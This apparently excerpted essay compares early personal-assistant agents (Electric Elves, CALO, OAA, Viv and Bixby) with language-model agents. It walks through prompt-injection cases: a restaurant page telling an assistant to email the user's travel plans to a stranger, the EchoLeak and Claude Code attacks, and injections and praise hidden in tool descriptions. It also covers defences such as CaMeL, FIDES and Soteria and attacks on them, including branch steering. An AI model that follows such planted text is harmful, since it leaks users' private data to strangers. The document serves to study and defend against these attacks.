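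The agents had other drawbacks for their users. They posted users' locations on a web page, and users felt they had less privacy. Users also had to trust the system with the credit card numbers it used to order lunch. Some started arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. The retrospective *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (2008) draws lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

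The developers made this before-and-after comparison in their own research group, without a control group. It does not separate the effect of the new calculations from the effects of the limit on rescheduling or the users' rules. Still, the developers published their agents' worst mistakes and the causes, and nothing comparable seems to exist for the other assistants.

### Bixby's reach and its missing record

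The dinners, flowers and Venmo payments in Viv's publicity were demonstrations, and they show what the software could do under favorable conditions with a chief executive operating it. Bixby was a real deployment. According to the headline of a 2018 interview with Cheyer, it could land in 500 million Samsung devices a year. That figure counts devices that might carry the assistant and doesn't show how many people let it buy anything.

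Samsung opened a marketplace for capsules through an update to its Galaxy Note 9, S9 and S10 phones. The first services included Spotify, Uber, Yelp, Google Maps and the American broadcaster NPR, with dozens more due within weeks. This was a respectable start, but so small a catalogue allowed few combinations, and the assistant's main selling point was combining services in ways nobody had foreseen.

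The marketplace also let users choose which company got their business. Samsung explained that if a user asked for a ride, Bixby would prompt her to pick a ride-hailing capsule. She could set one as her preferred capsule, and it would then handle later ride requests automatically. A user's choice is harder for a dishonest company to manipulate than the automatic scheduler in Viv's patent. But a saved preference is also a standing permission, and a user who has forgotten setting it may not notice that her usual provider has raised its prices.

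There appears to be no public record of how often Bixby misread a request that led to a purchase, how often users refused a confirmation, or how many capsules Samsung's reviewers rejected. There also seems to be no published account of a capsule that abused its access, but this is weak evidence that none did, because it is unclear whether anybody looked.

### What a clean record can prove

It is tempting to conclude that these assistants were safe because so few disasters are on record. Even the best of the records supports only a modest claim. Suppose that the redesigned Friday had a fixed chance p of making a catastrophic mistake at any given meeting, and that it handled 700 meetings without one. The probability of such a clean run is:

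(1 − p)⁷⁰⁰

The chance of 700 meetings without an error is 5 percent when the error rate p is about 0.43 percent, or one meeting in 233. A clean run of that length is therefore compatible with any error rate up to about 0.43 percent. At that rate, a user with 250 meetings in seven months could expect about one catastrophe. The calculation is generous to the system because it treats the meetings as independent, when many of them involved the same people week after week.

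CALO's simulated purchases do not support even that much, since the number of real trials is zero.

The limited authority of these systems also kept the damage small. Friday's worst mistakes wasted colleagues' time and embarrassed Tambe in front of a director. It made them by applying a rule too broadly and by letting a deadline force a decision, and the same errors would have been much more serious in an agent that could transfer money. OAA's prototypes were built mostly from SRI's own software, so a badly described service had few chances to cause trouble. The wider DARPA programme worked closely with military partners, according to SRI International's *A research project that developed an enduring personalized cognitive assistant*, but this shows only that they were interested in the technology and doesn't show how well its safeguards performed.

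More trials of the same kind would not have settled whether the safeguards worked, because an error rate from ordinary use is little guide to how an assistant performs under attack. An attacker who knows about a rare flaw can trigger it every time, even if ordinary users run into it by accident perhaps once in 233 meetings. The users of Electric Elves were colleagues who wanted the system to work, and nobody had much reason to exploit OAA's open permissions. These systems would probably have had few recorded disasters whether their safeguards were good or bad.

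### Why language models took over

These assistants seem to have been displaced because they took a lot of work to extend and could do only what somebody had described in advance, not because their safeguards failed.

CALO shows that recipes took human effort to build. Three years into the project, its task assistant had procedures for planning visits, scheduling meetings, reimbursing expenses, and communication and coordination. This is not a fair measure of how fast a team could write procedures, because much of the project's money went to other things, including research into learning. But CALO's developers judged that fully automatic learning was far from able to produce procedures this complex, so people had to write or correct them.

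In Bixby, outside developers did the modelling in a form specific to Bixby, and they also had to agree on concepts. If ten companies each defined their own version of "restaurant", connecting every version directly to every other would take 10 × 9 = 90 one-way conversions. A shared concept would reduce this to 20, one into it and one out of it for each company, but someone would have to design it and persuade the companies to adopt it.

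Even then, users ask for things no developer anticipated. A diner might want to know whether she could bring her own birthday cake to the restaurant. If no developer had declared a suitable goal or action, Bixby could not plan an answer. A language model can at least read a description of a messaging tool and work out that it could use it to ask the restaurant. It can also recognise that one company's "dining venue" is another's "restaurant" without anyone writing a conversion.

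Samsung has now rebuilt Bixby along these lines. Jisun Park, speaking for Samsung, described the earlier Bixby as an assistant that classified what the user said and carried out tasks from preset scenarios. The new one is built around a language model that generates its own plans. The team turned Bixby's individual functions into agents that the model can call as needed and combine to complete a single request.

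The phrase "preset scenarios" is hard to reconcile with Dynamic Program Generation, whose purpose was to avoid them. Park may have been simplifying, or describing the parts of Bixby that controlled the phone. Most requests may also have gone to a single capsule and needed little planning, as the example of the ride to the airport suggests. There is some reason to be cautious about Park's description, since Cheyer made almost the same complaint about Siri when he was promoting Viv, and companies rarely describe the product they are replacing at its best.

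The first public version of the new Bixby dealt mainly with the phone itself. On 20 February 2026, Samsung (2026) announced a beta test of what it called a conversational device agent. The agent let people change their phone's settings in ordinary language and answered questions with web searches by Perplexity, an AI search company. Samsung planned to release it in selected markets with version 8.5 of its phone software, One UI.

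It is unclear how much of the Viv design remains underneath. If the language model generates the plans, it has replaced the planner's main function. It could still call old capsules, and Samsung does not appear to have announced an end to them.

Unreleased versions from November 2026 go further. *One UI 9.5 may bring AI agent capabilities to Bixby* (Rao, 2026) reports that the assistant could carry out background tasks such as booking hotels and scheduling appointments, and that testers set it to fetch the exchange rate between the dollar and the Indian rupee every morning. The features could arrive with new phones in early 2027. *Samsung One UI 9.5 leak reveals Bixby 5.0 overhaul* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a memory feature that lets users save instructions themselves or have Bixby learn automatically from their conversations. The saved instructions resemble CALO's advice,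 while the automatic learning is closer to the first version of Friday. It could fail in the same way if Bixby draws a broad rule from a few conversations and then acts on it in the background.

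## What changed when a language model began choosing the calls?

A language-model agent can book the dinner without a recipe or a shared restaurant concept. Suppose its developer has connected it to the user's calendar, contacts and email, a web browser and a reservation service. The agent might then make these calls:

1. It searches the calendar for Thursday and finds the hotel.
2. It searches the web for restaurants near the hotel and opens the pages of three.
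3. It requests a table for four at the first restaurant, which turns out to be full.
4. It tries the second restaurant, where the kitchen closes at nine, and books a table for half past seven.
5. It looks up Dana's address and emails her the details.

These calls are much the same as those in Viv's plan, but Viv's planner chose its whole chain of calls before any service ran. The language model chose its fourth step after reading a web page and an error message, and different text in either could have led it to choose a different step.

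### What the agent gains

Many restaurants take bookings only through a form on their own website. No Bixby developer modelled those forms, but an agent that can operate a browser can fill them in. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists online forms, calendars and booking an appointment at a motor-vehicle office among the chores the model can handle. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, the model scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor.

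Agents can also use unfamiliar services. Many find their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed the descriptions of 367,174 MCP tools, including 169 entries named `send_email` with 78 different sets of inputs. Viv's planner would have needed somebody to connect each set to shared concepts. A language model can usually work out from the names which information goes in each input. Li and colleagues also asked five models to send an email with someone copied in, when only one of the available tools could do that. All five picked the right tool, even when it was second in the list.

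The third gain is that a language model can recover from errors no developer planned for. If a booking form rejects a phone number, the model can read the error message, add the country code and try again. Such improvised repairs can do damage even when nobody is attacking the agent, but they also save many ordinary tasks from failing.

### A sentence on a restaurant's page

Suppose the second restaurant's page contains a sentence telling AI assistants to send the user's travel plans to an email address. The restaurant's owner or someone posting a review may have put it there. The sentence enters the model's context with the rest of the page. If the model follows it, the next call sends the user's calendar to a stranger, through the same email tool the agent needs to write to Dana. The agent may then book the dinner, and the user might notice nothing.

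In *prompt injection*, the model follows text in *untrusted content* (content from anyone other than the agent's user or operator) as if it were an instruction from the user. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the attack indirect when the text arrives in something like a web page, an email or a tool's result. In a direct attack, the attacker types the text into the conversation. Indirect attacks are the main worry for a personal assistant because its user has little reason to attack it.

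An agent should act on some of the instructions it finds on web pages, such as a restaurant's request that parties of four or more telephone. The model therefore has to judge which sentences are useful information about the task and which are a stranger's attempt to give it a different task. Developers train models to make this distinction, and the models have become much better at it. But it is still a neural network's judgement, and in a basic agent no other software enforces it.

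Viv's planner never had to make that judgement, because its language component interpreted only the user's words. If a service had returned the restaurant's page, the page would have been a typed value, such as text. The plan could have shown it to the user or passed it to an action that accepted text, but no step would have searched it for goals. The malicious sentence could not have added an action to the plan or changed the email's recipient, which came from looking up Dana.

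A dishonest restaurant could still have lied about its prices, or falsely reported an error to trigger the response a developer had declared for it. If the plan copied the restaurant's description into the email, Dana would have received the malicious sentence too. But the restaurant could only have supplied values and triggered responses that a developer had already provided for.

This protection depended on which component received the text. If a programmer had passed incoming email to OAA's natural-language agent, a stranger's sentence could have become a goal in OAA too.

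### Broad access and no finished plan

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that injection is mainly a problem of authority. An agent that cannot send anything out cannot leak the calendar, whatever it reads. An agent with access to both the calendar and email can leak it through calls that are each permitted and do harm only in combination. Muruaga says that an agent's permissions typically stay the same for a whole session, and that the software that enforces them evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones.

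The dinner request needs both permissions, but only for one evening's hotel and one recipient. The agent often has much broader access, because the user has connected an entire email account and calendar. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists overly broad access tokens as a typical condition for attacks through cloud services, and advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

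OAA also granted broad authority, but an outsider who wanted to misuse its open permissions had to get a hostile program connected or find a flaw in one that was already connected. With a language-model agent, the outsider may only need to publish a web page that the agent later reads.

Such misuse is harder to catch because the basic language-model agent doesn't produce a finished plan. A program could have compared Viv's plan for the dinner with the request and found that it contained a single email, addressed to Dana. Software can inspect each of the agent's calls just before it runs, but a call that sends an email looks normal in a task that involves sending one. If the agent has written out its intended steps, a program can detect when it departs from them, though it may have a legitimate reason, such as the first restaurant being full.

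The types don't help much either. An MCP tool declares its inputs in a *schema*, which lists their names and basic types, such as text or number. Software can use the schema to reject the word "four" where a tool needs a number. But it can't catch a hotel's name given in place of a restaurant's, or the stranger's email address in place of Dana's, because all of these are text.

### Choosing between services

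OAA's facilitator relied on services' self-ratings. MCP agents choose tools largely by reading the providers' own descriptions, and a provider gains business whenever an agent picks its tool.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured how much a provider could gain by praising itself. In each trial, a small OpenAI model (GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini) received a request and two tool listings, and had to call one of the tools. Both listings had the same core description, but one also included praise with no checkable claim, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Wang ran every trial with the listings in both orders so that their position would not distort the result.

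Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did no better than praise. Position mattered even more. When the two listings were identical, the first was chosen roughly 86 percent of the time, a lead of about 72 points over the second.

Praise also got tools chosen for tasks they could not do. In some trials, the request exceeded a numeric limit in one tool's description, such as a 300 MB file for a tool that accepted at most 5 MB. Nano picked the inadequate tool in 16 percent of these trials without praise and 51 percent with it. Neither model made this mistake when the limit concerned a region or a language, which suggests that praise did the most harm when the model had to compare quantities.

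Larger models may be harder to sway. In an earlier, exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to sales language less than four other models did, although it too showed a position bias, preferring the second tool. It was the only one of the five whose choices changed noticeably after a warning that some tools were commercial partners.

A meta-agent could ignore OAA's ratings, which served no other purpose. Praise in a tool description is harder to remove because the model uses the same text to learn what the tool does. Wang recommends that tool directories put limits in separate fields, keep sales language away from agents and randomise the order of listings. These changes would bring tool descriptions closer to Viv's declarations. In the experiments, using separate fields without sales language raised nano's correct choices on numeric limits from 49 to 88 percent.

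Parts of a tool's description that weren't written to promote it can also affect whether a model chooses it. Li and colleagues changed one part of a description at a time and found that changes to the schema had the largest and most consistent effects. When they renamed an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1 to 10 percent of the time. When they renamed the field `receiver`, the rate was 35 to 51 percent. The models may reasonably have taken `recipient_id` to mean an account number rather than an email address. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the description matched the request in meaning. The two results are compatible because the *BiasBusters* experiments included scrambling whole descriptions, while Li and colleagues made small edits that left every tool usable.

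A tool description can also contain an injection. The model reads the descriptions of all the tools in its context, so a malicious description could influence a task even if the agent never called the tool.

### How often does injection succeed?

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for injection attacks, but measure them in different ways. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in June 2026. Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent use, including coding and browsing, while OpenAI reported a single score for one kind and Google published none.

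OpenAI has since added tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections and tries them on a model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that 3.77 percent of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of them, so about 0.21 percent succeeded. GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same family as Astra, did worse, with 2.87 percent of attacks succeeding, based on the score in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

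Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also improved on its predecessor. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and gives results from a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public injection competition that Gray Swan staff worked on with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes.

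| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect attacks | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection test | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

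These are large improvements, and an attacker who tries once against the best of these models will probably fail. However, OpenAI also used its automated attacker in training, so GPT-6 Astra had practised against attacks of the same general kind. And attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

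1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will often resist similar ones. According to VentureBeat, attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100 percent. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so a rate measured for one kind of agent may not predict the rate for another.

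An attacker can also reach many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a malicious page and 0.21 percent follow its instructions, the attack has 21 victims.

### Two products with known weaknesses

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. Cross describes it as a way to extract data by indirect injection without any action by the user. A confirmation like Bixby's would have helped only if Copilot had paused for it before the step that let the data out.

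The second case shows that a perfect test score does not rule out successful attacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a safety check replaces most of the questions to the user. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm tested it for Anthropic with 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, and that none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

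Like Friday's 700 meetings, the 720 failed attacks rule out only a rate above about 0.4 percent, and only for attacks like those in the test. Rehberger's attack differed in that, according to Heaton, it relied on steps the agent chose while trying to finish an ordinary job, and never told the model to do anything harmful. The agent's ability to work around obstacles therefore helped the attacker.

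Both cases are weaknesses in products that people were using, rather than thefts from those users, but they show that injection can work outside a company's own tests.

### The designs compared

Developers can add safeguards to a language-model agent, for example by finalizing its plan before it reads any untrusted content. The last column below describes an agent without added safeguards, protected only by its model's training.

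| | OAA | CALO | Viv and Bixby | Basic language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan visible in advance** | Partly; agents' code could hide many steps | Mostly; the recipes were readable, but SPARK chose among them as it went | Yes, until an error led to a new plan | No; it may write a plan but need not follow it |
| **Typed inputs** | No; matched by name and position | Preconditions could test some inputs | Yes, by concept, such as "restaurant" | Basic types only, such as text or number |
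| **Side-effect labels** | No | Optional tags in TIGER, an earlier prototype | Yes, but an unlabelled action counted as harmless | None that it must respect |
| **Narrow authority** | No; services were open to every agent by default | Only where the user had given advice | Confirmation of each order; broader access to personal data | No; it can do whatever the connected accounts allow |
| **Explicit errors** | Success or failure, often without a reason | Progress reports on each step, and explanations for the user | Named errors with declared responses | Error messages that the model interprets |
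| **Undo** | No | Separate procedures for some tasks | Only if a developer supplied a cancelling action | Only if a tool allows it and the model thinks to use it |

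## Can fixing the plan in advance protect a language-model agent?

Viv chose its steps before any outside service returned text, and a language-model agent can do the same. In a *plan-then-execute* design, a model writes the whole plan from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and a separate program carries it out. A restaurant's web page can then supply a value, such as a closing time, but it cannot add a step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares this to *control-flow integrity*, a software security term for keeping a program on the paths its author allowed.

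Fixing the plan in advance protects the steps but not the data that passes between them. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot make the agent call another tool, but can get a phishing message into the email.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write that researchers have converged since 2024 on enforcing rules outside the model instead of training it to refuse malicious instructions. Much of this work uses one system, CaMeL, as its point of comparison.

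### CaMeL: planning without reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The Schneier on Security post *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as an apparently important advance. CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans and one that reads.

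The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the dinner request, the program might look like this:

```
hotel   = find_hotel("Thursday")
pages   = search_web("restaurants near " + hotel.address)
places  = ask_quarantined("List the restaurants", pages)

booking = None
for place in places:
    if booking is None:
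        booking = book_table(place, 4, "Thursday", "19:30")

if booking is not None:
    dana = find_contact("Dana")
    send_email(dana.address, booking.details)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the actual calls. In the third line it passes the web pages to the second model, the *quarantined* model, which has no tools and extracts a list of restaurants. The interpreter stores that list in the variable `places`, which the planning model never sees. The loop then tries each restaurant until one has a table. This assumes that `book_table` returns `None` when a restaurant is full.

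Suppose one page contains the planted request from the previous section, which asks for the user's travel plans. The request may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a bad list of restaurants. As in Viv's plan, the agent still sends only one email, to the address in the user's contacts.

Bad data could still reach a legitimate tool, so CaMeL also labels every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short Python function that checks the call and its labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might require the address to come from the user or the user's contacts. If the planning model mistakenly wrote a program that took Dana's address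 from a web page, this policy would stop the email.

Policies about who may read a value are harder to get right. The hotel's address is private to the user, and the choice of restaurant depends on it, so the booking details inherit the restriction. A strict policy would block sending them to Dana, although the user asked for this. It would also block using the hotel's address in a web search. That search would disclose private information, although Bixby would have treated it as harmless. Still, somebody has to write exceptions to the policy before the agent can arrange the dinner.

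CaMeL does not protect against malicious tool descriptions, because the planning model must read the descriptions to write its program.

### How many tasks does CaMeL still complete?

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with injections that researchers can plant in the data. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, while an agent without it completed 84 percent.

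Other researchers have had less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on it succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, against 59 for the paper's own system. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. Many of the failures in their test had nothing to do with security, because the model had written a program that did not do what the user wanted. CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which notes that CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

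Planning is harder for CaMeL's planning model than for an ordinary agent, which can look at a search result and work out what it contains. CaMeL's model has to write code for a result it will never see, so developers have to add a description of each tool's output. Better models do this better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Running CaMeL inside each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

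### FIDES: hiding text instead of fixing the plan

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is less rigid. It lets the planning model choose its next step after each result, as an ordinary agent does, but hides the untrusted parts of the result from the model. *Information-flow control* means labelling data by origin and sensitivity, and blocking actions that would use it in forbidden ways.

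FIDES gives each value two labels. One shows whether the value is trusted, and anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

The model's context has labels too, and it starts out trusted. When a web search returns restaurant pages, FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also ask to read the contents, but then its whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES enforces two main policies:

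- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

An agent that has read a stranger's web page therefore cannot make a payment afterwards, whether or not the page contained an attack.

This would stop many ordinary tasks, so FIDES lets the planning model get limited information from untrusted text without reading it. Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry if any of three new emails proposes a meeting. The planning model can send the quarantined model a question restricted to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may be able to turn a no into a yes, but cannot fit an instruction into a single bit. A policy can therefore let the planning model create the calendar entry after receiving the answer.

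With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. FIDES without its policies let 21 through, and with them it let none through. These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had wrongly scored as successful attacks. The completion rates without any attack show what the protection cost:

| Simulated account | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
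|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all tasks, the ordinary agent completed about 82 percent and FIDES about 52 percent. Hiding text in variables reversed much of the drop in completion that the policies alone had caused, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 percent.

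Some of the same researchers later objected to this way of counting. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that real agents without such protection usually ask the user before doing anything consequential, so the fairer comparison is how much each agent can do without asking. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking. FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and their new agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1 percent.

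Prudentia does better because its planning model knows the policies and can plan around them. This is a good argument for anyone choosing between FIDES and constant confirmations, but it is weaker against an agent that its developer trusts to act without asking.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A user might reasonably ask an agent to "do the things on the list Dana emailed me", but no planner can turn that request into steps without knowing what is on the list. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether one sequence of calls would work whatever the data contained. By their percentages, about 20 of the 97 tasks have no such sequence, most of them in the banking and Slack accounts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) complains more generally that committing to a plan in advance gives up the flexibility that makes these agents useful.

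One answer is to ask the user. If Dana's list has ten items, an agent that reads it under FIDES needs approval for each of the ten actions that follow. Prudentia can instead ask the user to *endorse* the email, that is, declare it trustworthy, and then do all ten without asking again. But a user who endorses an email without noticing a planted instruction removes the protection. Kolluri and colleagues leave for future work the design of a screen that would help users notice such instructions.

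The planner can also write more branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where a fixed plan seems least likely to work. Their planning model had to write a branch in advance for each thing it expected might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. At run time, a quarantined model looked at the screen and answered questions such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and the interpreter followed the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans.

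Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could complete. The protected version did better than one might expect, completing 62 of them (57 percent) if a task counts as completed when any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt it completed 31. The first-attempt figure is more relevant for an assistant whose actions have side effects, because a user who wants one dinner booking can't let an agent make five attempts and keep the best.

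With the extra planning, the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an unprotected agent, a fairly modest increase. The same method built on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because FIDES calls the planning model again at every step.

### Harm inside a permitted step

An attacker can exploit the branches in a fixed plan by supplying false information that leads the interpreter down one of them. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, and the agent clicks on it because the plan has a branch for dismissing cookie banners. They tried to catch such deception by checking the screen against the page's underlying code and by asking a second model, but both checks failed against some attacks. Policies help little here because the only action is a click, which may dismiss a banner or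 open a malicious site depending on where it lands.

False values remain a serious weakness even when tools are well defined. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using planted false data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time against an unprotected agent, 25.0 percent against CaMeL without policies and 23.1 percent against CaMeL with them. In the dinner example, a restaurant could reach the top of the list by lying about its rivals. A policy based only on labels cannot distinguish a false closing time from a true one, because both come from the same untrusted page.

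Text that an agent passes on can also carry an attack to someone else. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that if a quarantined model drafts an email, an attacker may get the model to include a new injection aimed at the recipient. Dana's own assistant might then read the email and follow the injected instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen inside a single system. They built three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent took the user's request, a second agent searched a database and a third sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The first two agents safely handled an instruction planted in the database as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request, including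 the planted instruction, as if the user had written it. The planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instructions. In the reported tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channels reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

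### Checking the plan against rules

A written plan is also something that software can check for ordinary mistakes, as Viv's planner checked types. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give each tool a *contract*, made up of a precondition, like those in CALO's recipes, and a *postcondition*, which says what will be true after the call. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and promise to return a confirmation number. Soteria also has rules about whole sequences of calls. One of its airline rules says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not already flown:

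∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no completed flights. The symbol ≺ means "came before".

The language model writes its plan as a graph of steps, with a condition on each branch. A verifier called Dafny then works through the graph, keeping track of everything it can know at each step. If Σ stands for what it knows, g for the condition on a branch and P for the precondition of the next tool, it has to prove:

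Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

Suppose the booking tool for the dinner accepts parties of no more than twelve. The plan sets the party at four, so the verifier can prove that this precondition is met without calling the restaurant. It also checks that the plan cannot get stuck, as it could if it had a branch for bookings less than 24 hours old but none for older ones. If a proof fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 95.6 percent of plans passed within that limit.

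A second language model carries out the plan and may depart from it, so Soteria checks every call again just before it runs. If it blocks a call, the plan shows what else the agent could do. He and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. These are the success rates with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | No safeguards | Best of three other safeguards | Soteria |
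|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Long computer tasks | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria never broke a rule across 207 tasks and four models, but the scoring used the same rules that the software enforced, and He and colleagues corrected some of them while auditing the results. The higher success rates are therefore better evidence that the method is useful. An airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without safeguards, because Soteria made a new plan each time the customer spoke. The long computer tasks needed only one plan and cost less than half as much with Soteria as without safeguards.

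Much of this came from the run-time check. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verified plans alone still led to 12 violations and a 50 percent success rate. Adding the check removed the violations and raised success to 60 percent. With Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 38 to 62 percent.

These tests covered ordinary mistakes, not attacks. The model that carries out the plan reads tool results, so an injection could still influence what it does within the rules. A rule that every email address must come from the user's contacts would protect the dinner request. Without such a rule, Soteria would not block an email to a stranger.

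Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply similar rules without requiring a plan. Their software checks the *trace*, the record of calls an agent has made so far. One rule reads:

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point", so every search must eventually be followed by a citation. An agent that searches, cites, searches again and then answers has broken the rule, because no citation follows the second search. But the software could not have blocked any of those calls, because the agent might still have added the citation before it finished. AgentLTL can block a call that comes too early, but it can detect a missing call only when the agent finishes.

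A finished plan is therefore an advantage for enforcing rules about things that must happen. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path leaves out a required step, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model for repair. In a simulated security office, it caught all seven plans that the researchers had deliberately broken, including one that opened an incident ticket and never closed it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, which the researchers expected because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT cannot replace run-time checks, because some facts, such as who has access to a shared file, are unknown until the program runs. It could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance.

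AgentLTL's results also show that blocking a call does not always help. When the software blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist, five of seven models followed the rules better. When it ended the run after repeated violations, four of the seven did worse than under either of the other settings, because they had no chance to recover.

### Who writes the rules?

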